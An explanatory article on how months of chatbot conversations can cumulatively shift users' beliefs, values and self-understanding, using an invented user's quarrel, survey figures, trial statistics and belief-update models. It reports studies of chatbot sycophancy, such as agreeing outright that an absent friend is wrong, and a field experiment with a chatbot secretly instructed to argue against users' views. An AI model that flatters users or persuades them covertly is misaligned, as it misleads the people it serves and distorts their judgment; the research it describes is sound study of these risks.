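# The cumulative influence of AI conversation on users' beliefs and self-understanding

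## The basic facts about chatbots, memory and belief change

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. People use chatbots for homework, computer code and recipes, but also to talk about their own lives, sometimes with the same chatbot for months. The cumulative influence of AI conversation is the combined effect of all these conversations on a person's beliefs about the world, other people and themselves.

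Joan, an invented user, quarrels with her friend Beth, who told a colleague that Joan was looking for another job. That evening Joan describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks whether it shows that Beth can't be trusted. The chatbot sensibly replies that Beth may have been careless rather than malicious, and that Joan has good reason to feel hurt. Joan returns the next evening with a detail she had forgotten, then again when Beth doesn't answer a message, and she keeps returning for six weeks. The chatbot never tells her to end the friendship. By the end she thinks that Beth can't be trusted, and she has started to think of herself as someone who trusts people too easily. The chatbot may have led her to these views, but she might also have reached them alone or by talking to her sister, and Beth may really be untrustworthy.

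### How many people do this

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About half (49%) used chatbots. One in five chatbot users, or one in ten of all adults, used them for emotional support or advice. Among all adults under 30, including those who didn't use chatbots, the share was one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

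Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, reached almost the same number by a different method. In May they classed 27% of US adult internet users as "companion users", but that label includes anyone who had used AI for amusement. Joan is closer to the 38% of companion users, or about 10% of internet users, who had asked for advice on personal matters in the previous six months. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's illustrated write-up of the same poll, also titled *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), reports that 53% of companion users agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 35% said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much.

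Other estimates run from under 3% to nearly a third, mostly because the researchers asked different people about different things. Enock and Margetts, of the Oxford Internet Institute, found that 31% of regular UK users go to chatbots for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a similar share of adults who use generative AI, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England said they used chatbots for mental health support. Joan probably wouldn't describe her evenings as mental health support, so a question with that wording could easily miss people like her.

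Companies can count conversations instead of people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sorted about 639,000 conversations from March and April. Roughly 6% asked for personal guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships, so about 4,500 conversations in the sample were broadly like Joan's. These figures don't show how many people go back to one question for weeks.

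### How a chatbot produces a reply

When Joan sends a message, the system combines the company's standing instructions to the model, the conversation so far and her new message into one long text. This text, called the context, is what the model can read when it writes a reply. The model calculates how likely each possible word, or fragment of a word, is to come next. The system picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so Joan could send the same message twice and get two different answers.

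The model's parameters, the billions of numbers set in training, stay fixed during the conversation. Only the context changes. By the twentieth message it consists largely of Joan's grievances and the chatbot's own earlier sympathy, and the next reply has to continue from there. The effect can be large. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated positions after ten rounds of discussion with the OpenAI model.

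GPT-5 has newer successors, but all chatbots of this design have the growing context that this 2025 paper examined. Anthropic uses the same tendency in testing. Its researchers give a new model the first part of an old conversation in which an earlier model flattered the user, because it is harder for a model to change its behavior when it treats those replies as its own.

When Joan opens a new conversation the next evening, the context starts without any of this. The company may keep the transcript, and Joan can scroll back through it, but the model cannot read it unless the system puts it into the new context. Joan, however, remembers the last conversation, and what it left her thinking affects how she words her opening message. On the first evening she asks whether the quarrel means anything, and by the tenth she is asking why Beth keeps doing this to her. A series of conversations can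 therefore influence her even if the chatbot has no memory of the earlier ones.

Memory is information about a user that a chatbot stores and brings into later conversations. In most products, the system adds text to the model's context before it responds, such as short notes, passages from old chats or a summary of who the user is. If a note says that Joan's friend betrayed a confidence, Joan doesn't have to tell the story again. But the model also receives her side of the quarrel as fact, possibly even when she has asked about something else. Adding this text doesn't change the model's parameters. A company may also train later models on users' conversations, where its terms and the user's settings allow, but that is a separate and much slower process.

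A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor conversation partner, so companies train it further. In one standard method, people see two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. The company trains a second model on many such choices to predict which replies people will prefer, then adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that its replies get higher scores from the second model. This has made chatbots far more useful, but it also rewards whatever people like, which is often agreement. Someone who compares two replies to Joan knows only her side of the quarrel and may well prefer the reply that supports her. This is probably one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or affirm the user when the facts do not warrant it.

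Sycophancy is more common on some subjects than others. Anthropic found it in 9% of the guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships, where a common form was for Claude to agree outright that the absent person was in the wrong. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not. A Claude model graded the conversations, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. To lower the rate, Anthropic trained newer models on invented relationship scenarios, with another copy of Claude grading the replies against written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 then showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, though the two models also differed in other ways.

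### What can change in a user

Joan's beliefs, attitudes and values could each change over her six weeks. A belief is something she takes to be true, with more or less confidence, such as that Beth gave away the secret on purpose. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of someone or something, such as her new coolness towards Beth. A value is a standard she applies across many situations, such as that loyalty matters more than frankness.

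Self-concept means a person's beliefs about their own traits and abilities, as questionnaires measure them. Joan might rate the statement "I am a good judge of character" from 1 to 7. Self-understanding also includes the person's account of their past, motives, values and relationships. If Joan comes to see Beth as the latest in a long line of friends who let her down, her self-understanding has changed, even if none of her ratings have. In *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue that habits people form with chatbots carry over into their dealings with other people.

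Even a single belief can change in two ways. A person may give a different answer, or may give the same answer with a different degree of confidence. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, built an experiment around this distinction. Participants placed a slider between 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) and 100 (certainly true, or completely agree), read one AI message, and placed the slider again. The slider could not rest on 50, so everyone had to take a side. The researchers then subtracted 50 from each rating, which makes the sign show the side and the size show the conviction. With *x*₀ as the rating before the message, *x*₁ as the rating after it, and *a* as +1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it:

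- belief switch = 1 if *x*₀ × *x*₁ < 0, and otherwise 0
- belief shift = *a* × (*x*₁ − *x*₀)

Suppose Joan initially rates the statement "Beth can be trusted" at 80, which becomes +30. She reads a reply that casts doubt on Beth and drops to 60, or +10. Both numbers are positive, so there is no switch, but the shift is −1 × (10 − 30) = 20 points towards the chatbot's side. The next evening, a similar reply takes her from 60 to 45, or −5. The sign has changed, so there is a switch, but the shift is only 15 points. A yes-or-no question would have shown no change on the first evening and a complete change of mind on the second, although she moved further on the first.

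This is common. The 304 participants, all in the United States, each judged 24 statements, half factual and half matters of opinion. In 21.0% of responses, they switched to the AI's side. In another 37.7%, they moved towards it without switching, becoming surer of a view the AI supported or less sure of one it opposed. Nearly two thirds of the responses that moved towards the AI therefore involved no change of answer. In 19.3% of responses, people moved away from the AI's position, partly because some had misread which side it took.

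Tone also affected how far people moved. Messages in a neutral tone produced an average shift of 15.6 points, against 13.2 for very confident ones and 10.6 for hedged ones, and only the neutral tone produced reliably more switches than hedging did. People with weaker initial beliefs moved further, so somebody like Joan, who comes to the chatbot because she is unsure, may also move further. But Wu and colleagues tested only single messages. Because every participant saw AI messages, the comparison between tones is sound but the total movement is harder to interpret, since some people might have adjusted the slider simply because they had a second chance to think.

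### How to tell what the chatbot contributed

The usual remedy is a randomised trial with a control group. Imagine 200 people who have each just quarrelled with a friend. Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to discuss the quarrel with a chatbot every evening for two weeks, and the other 100, the control group, to write about it in a diary. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how badly the friends behaved. Both groups begin with an average trust in the friend of 66 out of 100. After two weeks, the average is 60 in the diary group and 56 in the chatbot group.

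The chatbot group lost ten points and the diary group lost six, so the estimated effect of the chatbot, compared with a diary, is −4 rather than −10. Comparing the chatbot with a different chatbot would measure a different effect and might give a different number.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of the participants who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 75% later reported following its advice. That figure alone doesn't show how many would have done the same thing anyway. The trial's other main finding, that the advice did not improve well-being, makes fuller use of the randomisation because it comes from comparing groups.

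Whether four points is a lot depends on how much people differ to begin with. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread. When ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. If the SD in the imaginary trial is 20 points, the effect is −4 ÷ 20 = −0.2 SD. Cohen's d, a common version of this ratio, lets researchers compare trials that used different scales. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. An effect of −0.2 SD means that about 58% of the chatbot group score below the control group's average, compared with 50% if the chatbot had made no difference.

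The size of the trial also matters. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) runs from about −9.5 to +1.5 points. Because this range includes zero, the researchers would have to report a null result even though the chatbot may have had a real effect. With 1,000 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from about −6 to −2.

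A mean effect of −4 could come from everyone losing four points of trust, or from one person in ten losing 40 while nobody else changed. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare the spread of ratings in the two groups as well as the averages.

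## What makes a series of replies directional

Directional influence is an average push on users' views towards one side, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is what the users would have come to think without the chatbot, or with a different one. With *x*₀ and *x*₁ again as a user's ratings before and after:

- directional influence = average of (*x*₁ − *x*₀) with the chatbot − average of (*x*₁ − *x*₀) under the baseline

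In the imaginary trial with the diaries, this is the effect of −4 points.

The formula doesn't depend on any single reply. The chatbot might lean towards Joan on Monday and towards Beth on Tuesday, with decent reasons both times, and still lean towards Joan a little more often over six weeks. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) describes a loaded die that shows a five on one throw in five, compared with one in six for a fair die. Reading one of Joan's transcripts is much like watching one throw of that die, because no single throw could prove that it is loaded.

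A single reply can also be badly one-sided without any directional influence. If such replies favor each side equally often, the average may stay the same.

### Shared push, entrenchment and convergence

All users may move towards the same view, whatever they thought at the start (a shared push). Each user may instead move further in the direction they already leaned (entrenchment), or towards the model's own view from whichever side they start (convergence).

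A straight line can describe all three. Suppose ratings run from −50 to +50, and the change in a user's rating, compared with the baseline, depends only on *x*₀. With invented numbers:

| | Change in rating | User who starts at −30 | User who starts at +30 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared push | −4 | ends at −34 | ends at +26 | −4 |
| Entrenchment | 0.1 × *x*₀ | ends at −33 | ends at +33 | 0 |
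| Convergence on a model at +10 | 0.1 × (10 − *x*₀) | ends at −26 | ends at +28 | +1 |

A researcher looking only at the average change would find the shared push, miss the entrenchment and probably attribute the convergence to chance. To find entrenchment, the researcher has to count a change as positive when it moves the user further towards the side they started on. Both users in the middle row then score +3.

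Real conversations can mix these patterns. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people whether feminism has not gone far enough (0) or has gone too far (10). Some participants then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views without AI. When the researchers gave the model no side to take, participants who talked to it ended up 0.37 points closer to "not far enough" than the control group, which looks like a shared push. But the shift was also about 0.12 points larger for each point a participant had initially leaned towards "too far", as it would be under convergence.

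A chatbot that validates whatever the user believes is the clearest candidate for entrenching those beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants talked to a chatbot with no special instructions, one instructed to validate their beliefs, or one that challenged them. The researchers' main finding was that the validating chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence.

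Opposition may entrench people too. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three used the same facts, but one framed them in favour of cuts, one in favour of increases and one neutrally. On average, people moved in the direction of the framing. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. Some of those who resisted ended up with more extreme views than they started with. The experiment was exploratory, and 178 of the 514 recruits dropped out or failed to finish. Some people become more extreme after any conversation, so these counts mean little without the same count for the neutral chatbot.

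### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can change the size of an effect and even its sign. Suppose the imaginary trial had two more groups, and every group started with an average trust of 66. One new group discusses the quarrel with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, and ends at 57. The other discusses it with a friend, who mostly takes their side, and ends at 51. The original chatbot group ends at 56, which is 1 point below the neutral chatbot group but 5 points above the friend group.

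| Baseline | Trust under the baseline | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Diary | 60 | −4 |
| Neutral chatbot | 57 | −1 |
| Another friend | 51 | +5 |

A claim that a chatbot pushes people one way is incomplete without the alternative the chatbot is being compared with. Depending on that alternative, the same chatbot turned people against their friends, made almost no difference, or protected the friendship.

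Researchers have used all three sorts of baseline. Frantzi and colleagues had their control group speak about feminism by themselves, which removes the effect of thinking aloud from the comparison. Among participants whose chatbot was instructed to maintain that feminism has gone too far, the raw average changed only modestly, but the effect relative to the control group was 0.38 points in the chatbot's direction.

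Wise and colleagues compared their framed chatbots with the neutral one. This isolates the effect of the framing, but any push shared by all three chatbots would cancel out. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, also compared an affirming AI mainly with a neutral one, because affirmation and challenge may each have an effect. A difference between an affirming chatbot and a challenging one could therefore come from either. They added a challenging chatbot as a third group in two of their studies.

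Replies can also be compared with human advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If people approved of 40 such actions in 100, the models would approve of about 60. This comparison covers only the replies, so it doesn't by itself show how much further users' beliefs move.

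The right baseline depends on the decision. Joan, who is deciding whether to open the app or call her sister, needs the human baseline. A company choosing between two versions of a model needs to compare them with each other.

### A small push among a lot of scatter

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each conversation pushes a user's view by 0.01 SD in one direction and also moves it up or down by a random amount with an SD of 0.1. The random part might come from the user's mood or from chance in the model's wording.

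The pushes all point the same way, so after *T* conversations they total 0.01*T*. The random movements partly cancel. If they are independent, their variances (the squares of the SDs) sum to *T* × 0.1², so the SD of their total is 0.1√*T*. The total push does not reach this SD until *T* = 100, when both equal 1.

| Conversations | Total push (SD) | Scatter (SD) | Users who have moved in the direction of the push |
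|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 42 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 74% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 400 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 98% |

The row for 42 conversations covers Joan's six weeks if she talks to the chatbot every evening. By then, a quarter of users have still moved against the push. Without the push, about a quarter would have moved 0.42 SD or more in its direction by chance. So even a perfect record of Joan's opinions wouldn't be enough to tell whether her chatbot is directional.

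Researchers can do better because the random movements of different people also cancel. If a trial could measure opinions perfectly, it would need about 1,600 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a push of 0.01 SD after one conversation. Real measurements are imperfect, so a trial needs more people. In Frantzi and colleagues' control group, ratings before and after the recording correlated at 0.94, which implies that a person's rating typically changed by about 0.35 SD. With that much variation, the trial needs about 19,000 people per group. A null result from a few hundred people after one chat is therefore almost no evidence against a push this small.

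On these assumptions, a longer trial would need far fewer people, about 50 per group after 42 conversations. But the calculation assumes that the effect of each conversation is permanent. If most of that effect fades by the next evening, the total may never get large.

### The martingale test

Probability theory offers another way to look for directional influence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, state that a person who updates beliefs correctly expects, on average, to believe tomorrow what they believe today. In symbols, E[*x*₁ | *x*₀] = *x*₀, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are now probabilities. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

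Suppose Joan thinks there is a 70% chance that Beth let a secret slip by accident. She plans to ask Beth about it, and thinks Beth is 80% likely to apologise if it was an accident and 30% likely if it was deliberate.

- Chance of an apology: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65
- Joan's belief after an apology: 0.56 ÷ 0.65 = 0.86
- Joan's belief after no apology: 0.14 ÷ 0.35 = 0.40
- Average of the two, weighted by their chances: 0.65 × 0.86 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.70

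Her belief is certain to move, possibly a long way, but she can't expect it to move in a known direction. If she could, she would already have a reason to change her mind now.

If Joan notices that she trusts Beth less after every evening with the chatbot, she can predict that tomorrow's conversation will lower her trust again. Either she should lower it now, or the conversations are influencing her through something other than evidence. For instance, the chatbot might have given much the same reply whatever she told it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that is likely to agree whether a user asks if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Because it would agree either way, its agreement carries no information about movies, and a rational listener who knew this would ignore it.

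He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the principle into a statistic. They fit the line

- *x*₁ − *x*₀ = β₀ + β₁*x*₀ + error

and use the slope β₁ as the score. For a rational reasoner the expected slope is zero. A positive slope means that beliefs which start high tend to rise further, which is entrenchment. The researchers applied this to language models, not to users. They had a second model rate the belief expressed at the start and at the end of each piece of reasoning, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. Starting beliefs predicted the changes across a wide range of models and instructions, and where the right answer was known, higher scores went with lower accuracy.

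To apply the same test to people, researchers would need to check β₀ as well as the slope, because a push shared by everyone appears only in β₀. Noise is another problem, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out for this score. If Joan's first rating happens to be too high, her next will probably be lower, so noisy ratings look like convergence even when nothing has influenced anyone. A control group has the same noise, so researchers can subtract its slope. They would also need many different questions, because a thousand people who learn the same surprising fact will all rationally move the same way.

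The main objection to the test is that its result depends on who makes the prediction. Joan can't predict which way her estimate will move, but somebody better informed often can. Say her sister is 90% sure that it was an accident. The sister would put the chance of an apology at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, so she would expect Joan's estimate to end up at 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.40, or about 0.75. Neither is making a mistake, yet the sister predicts a rise of five points and Joan predicts none.

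Kartik and colleagues proved that this holds generally, under fairly mild conditions on the beliefs and the evidence. When two people disagree, each expects new information to bring the other closer to their own view, and expects more informative evidence to do so more strongly. Francetich and Kreps proved a related result about the truth. In their example, Alice gives a 10% chance that the die is loaded, and it is. A five raises her belief to 11.76%, while any other number, which comes up on 80% of throws, lowers it to 9.64%. Most throws therefore move her away from the truth, but her average belief after one throw is 10.064%, slightly closer to it.

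A researcher might correctly predict which way users will move because the chatbot has a fixed lean, or because it gives users good evidence that the researcher already had. A correct prediction therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong with the chatbot. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could write two versions of a quarrel between a user and a friend, one in which the friend is clearly innocent and one in which she is clearly guilty. A chatbot that follows the evidence should move users in opposite directions. If both groups end up trusting the friend less, evidence can't be the whole explanation.

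This remedy works poorly for values, where there may be no agreed fact to change. Frantzi and colleagues think their results reflect a tendency in the model, but they concede that there may be fewer persuasive, widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far. Their experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

### Chatbots that recommend nothing

Non-directive replies, which recommend no conclusion and leave the judgment to the user, can still have a directional influence. Whether influence is directional depends on where users' views end up, not on how the replies are written.

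Psychotherapists faced this problem decades ago. *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (Rogers, 1946) describes the non-directive approach founded by Carl Rogers, in which the therapist listens with warmth and understanding and lets the client find the way forward. In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax analysed recordings from one of Rogers's cases and found that even Rogers responded with more warmth and empathy to some kinds of statement than to others. Several of the kinds he favoured became more common as the therapy went on, but Truax had only one case and no control group, so the client might have come to talk that way regardless.

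A chatbot that only helps people think still has to choose which considerations to raise and how long to dwell on each. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether these choices matter. They gave 200 US adults each three real dilemmas from advice forums, one after another. In one, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person facing it and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

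Only the second dilemma involved AI. A quarter of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, a quarter with Claude and a quarter with Gemini, for at least five messages or up to ten minutes. These participants all sent the same neutral opening message, so that the model had no early opinion to agree with. Each model had instructions to act as a thinking partner and never to recommend anything or settle the question. The instructions didn't mention any values. The last quarter, the baseline group, read a fixed text that AI had written about the dilemma.

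The questionnaire measured four broad groups of values: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE, which covers achievement and power), conservation (CO, which covers security and tradition) and self-transcendence (ST, which covers care for others). The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating, so that the scores reflected priorities and not a habit of giving high marks. They then calculated

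- personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) ÷ 7 − (CO + ST) ÷ 2

where the weights reflect the number of questions in each group. A score above zero means that personal values outweigh social ones.

All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the conversations, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the baseline group, 0.38 more in the Claude group and 0.31 more in the Gemini group. With a starting standard deviation (SD) of 0.837, these are effects of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 SD. By the usual convention, such effects are between small and medium, and they are about as large as those of exercises psychologists design to change people's values.

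By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences from the baseline group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. With 50 people per group, the trial was too small to detect a remaining effect of 0.01 SD, but it provides no evidence that one such chat permanently changes anyone's values.

People who had talked to three different companies' models all shifted temporarily in the same direction, but the researchers found no sign that their values or written advice had become more alike. Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. Raw ratings for self-transcendence barely moved, so participants didn't report caring much less about others. How much people liked the AI didn't reliably predict how far they shifted, so Joan couldn't rely on feeling pushed as a warning.

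The comparison group had also read AI text, and its scores gradually moved towards personal focus. The trial therefore measured what the conversation added, not the full effect of AI compared with none. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift might come from extra thinking time. Even so, Rahman and colleagues have reason to conclude that "non-directive support can still be normatively directional", if only for a short time.

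Frantzi and colleagues used the label "non-directive" more loosely, for a model to which they had assigned no stance. That model was free to argue, and it introduced new evidence or examples in 73% of its conversations. It was also sycophantic in 98% of them, according to another AI model that the researchers had checked against human coders. Across the whole experiment, sycophancy was associated with a more pleasant conversation and a stronger sense of agreement, but not with a change of opinion. This null result is weaker than it looks because few conversations lacked sycophancy and the researchers did not assign it at random. Still, a chatbot can evidently sound as if it supports a user's position while the user moves towards a different one.

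### The trajectory neglect argument

If a push can hide in a series of acceptable replies, then checking replies one at a time may miss it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, build a general argument on this point. They define "trajectory neglect" as the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use, when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

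1. Some harms depend on a trajectory, the whole sequence of a user's exchanges with the changes in both the user and the chatbot over time.
2. People who assess AI safety tend to look for catastrophes, bad outputs and clear incidents.
3. These assessments can miss a harmful trajectory, because every reply in it may be acceptable.
4. Chatbots could plausibly produce such trajectories, since they tailor replies to the user, draw inferences from what the user says, may remember it, and serve the same person in many parts of life.
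5. So the absence of unacceptable replies in a sample doesn't show that a chatbot is safe for sustained use.

Li and colleagues illustrate the first premise with a scenario very close to Joan's. A person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind and plausible, but over many sessions the assistant keeps validating the same account, and alternatives become harder to consider. They don't present the scenario as evidence that this happens.

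The second premise is too sweeping if it means that companies only look at replies one by one. Anthropic averaged over many replies when it measured sycophancy in its guidance conversations. But it still measured only what the model wrote, without any data on what users came to believe.

The third premise is the strongest. In the illustration above, someone who judges a single conversation is looking for a push of 0.01 in a scatter of 0.1. Li and colleagues add three practical difficulties. A gradual change has no dramatic moment to attract attention. Its cause is also hard to establish. If a person becomes isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both may be true. Finally, researchers have to decide what to measure, for how long and against which baseline.

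The fourth premise needs more evidence. It rests largely on a comparison with social media, where, for example, people who received positive feedback for expressing outrage later expressed more of it. Li and colleagues call the tighter feedback between chatbots and users a hypothesis. The conclusion in step 5 doesn't depend on this premise, since a test of single replies can't establish something it doesn't measure. But how urgently anyone should act on it depends on how often harmful trajectories occur.

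Li and colleagues also concede that repetition isn't harmful in itself. It helps people learn, advice is often meant to change minds, and an assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. To call a trajectory harmful, a researcher has to name a bad outcome and show that AI use contributed to it. Directional influence requires only an average push in some direction relative to a baseline, whether or not that push wrongs anyone.

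The main objection that Li and colleagues consider is that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They answer that the evidence required should depend on the product, so a tool for one isolated task needs less than a persistent personal adviser. That seems reasonable, and the arithmetic of push and scatter supports it, since someone who uses a tool twice receives at most two small pushes.

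### A tutor and a mirror

Teaching true facts counts as directional influence, whether the tutor is a human or an AI. If half the students think that the Sun goes round the Earth before a lesson and hardly any do afterwards, the lesson has had a strong directional influence compared with no lesson. The students' views have also converged on the tutor's. The definition includes this case, even though some people think of directional influence as a kind of bias, because excluding it would require researchers to establish what is true before they could measure influence. Nobody can do that for many of the questions people bring to chatbots.

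Other comparisons show what is different about the tutor. Compared with a second competent tutor, the tutor has about zero effect on what students believe. If the facts were reversed, an honest tutor would push students in the opposite direction. The students couldn't have predicted how their minds would change, although the tutor could.

A chatbot that only restates the user's own views in better prose is harder to classify. Suppose 100 users have each quarrelled with a friend, and their trust in the friend starts at 60 for half of them and 40 for the other half. After a month of talking to the chatbot, the first group is at 65 and the second at 35. The average is still 50, so there is no shared push, but everybody has moved five points further in the direction they already leaned. The chatbot has entrenched them if keeping a diary instead would have left their trust unchanged. If a diary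 would have had the same effect, the chatbot has no directional influence compared with it, however much it agrees with them.

An even split is unlikely in practice, because people who feel wronged are probably more inclined to ask about a quarrel. Suppose 80 of the 100 start at 40 and 20 start at 60. The mirror has no bias against friends and treats both groups exactly as before, but average trust falls from 44 to 41 because most of the people asking start at the lower level.

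## Whether small influences add up or fade

The calculation for 42 evenings treated every push as permanent, but opinions often drift back. Joan may feel slightly cooler towards Beth at bedtime and almost as warm as before by morning. How far her opinion can move in six weeks therefore depends on retention, the share of an earlier shift in belief that lasts until the next conversation.

Write *b* for the push from each conversation and *r* for retention, and measure the shift from the baseline in SD. Then

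- next shift = *r* × present shift + *b*

Take *b* = 0.01 SD, as before, and *r* = 0.9. The first conversation moves Joan by 0.01 SD. By the next evening 0.009 is left, and the second conversation brings the total to 0.019. She loses a tenth of the total each time, so the loss grows with the total until it equals the new push. The shift then stops rising, at

- final level = *b* ÷ (1 − *r*)

| Retention | Shift after 42 conversations (SD) | Final level (SD) |
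|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.42 | no limit |

After two conversations, the shift is nearly the same at *r* = 0.9 (0.0190 SD) as at *r* = 0.99 (0.0199 SD), but it eventually becomes ten times larger at 0.99. Retention also determines how quickly the shift fades if Joan deletes the app. Half of it is gone in a week at 0.9 per day, compared with about ten weeks at 0.99.

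A shift can also level off because the user's opinion is converging on the view the model expresses. If each conversation moves Joan a tenth of the remaining way towards that view, her opinion follows the same curve as it would with fading, but it stays where it is when the conversations stop. Researchers have to keep measuring after the last conversation to tell fading from convergence.

### What changes retention and the push

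How much small influences add up depends heavily on the time between conversations. If a shift loses 3% of its size each day, *r* is 0.97 for someone who talks to the chatbot every evening, 0.81 for a weekly user and 0.40 for a monthly user. With the same push of 0.01 SD per conversation, their shifts level off at about 0.33, 0.05 and 0.02 SD. The same replies could therefore matter to Joan but make almost no difference to an occasional user.

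Repetition probably affects both *r* and *b*. Going over a story again helps a person remember it, which raises *r*. But an argument heard for the tenth time contains little that is new, which lowers *b*. Joan brings new details every evening, so her conversations may run out of new material more slowly than a political campaign would.

Arguing back during a conversation lowers *b*. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always took the opposite side, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine, and they changed their minds more. Joan's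 chatbot mostly sympathises with her, so she has even less reason to argue.

Other people can change *r*. If Joan's sister notices that Joan has turned against Beth and reminds her of ten good years, part of the shift may disappear before the next evening. Colleagues who have heard only Joan's account may reinforce the shift. If her sister would have defended Beth anyway, that defence is part of the baseline and doesn't shrink the chatbot's effect. But if Joan stops ringing her sister because the chatbot is easier to reach, the lost conversations count towards *b*.

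All of this treats *b* as fixed, although Joan's changed views may affect what she types and therefore what the chatbot replies.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most direct test of small influences over many weeks is a political field experiment with 3,160 registered voters, nearly all from California and Florida (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search and a voice mode, and participants used it for four weeks before the experiment itself began. The researchers asked people who already used another chatbot to bring over a summary of their preferences. During those four weeks, average trust in the new chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

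The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everybody. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or AI. They randomly divided the participants into three groups:

- The control group (1,106 people) used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks.
- The stealth group (1,422) used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's own earlier position on UBI. It was to do so only where the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two.
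- The single-shot group (632) used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI inside the final survey.

Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, 2,566 people in total.

The stealth group ended up 0.034 SD closer to the side the chatbot had argued than participants whose chatbot had no such instruction (95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069). The single overt conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. If support for a $1,500 monthly payment were counted as votes, the stealth instruction would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point (with an interval that includes zero) and the overt conversation by 21 points.

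The researchers also included one UBI question in seven weekly surveys. The estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD. None was statistically significant, and they did not clearly grow over time.

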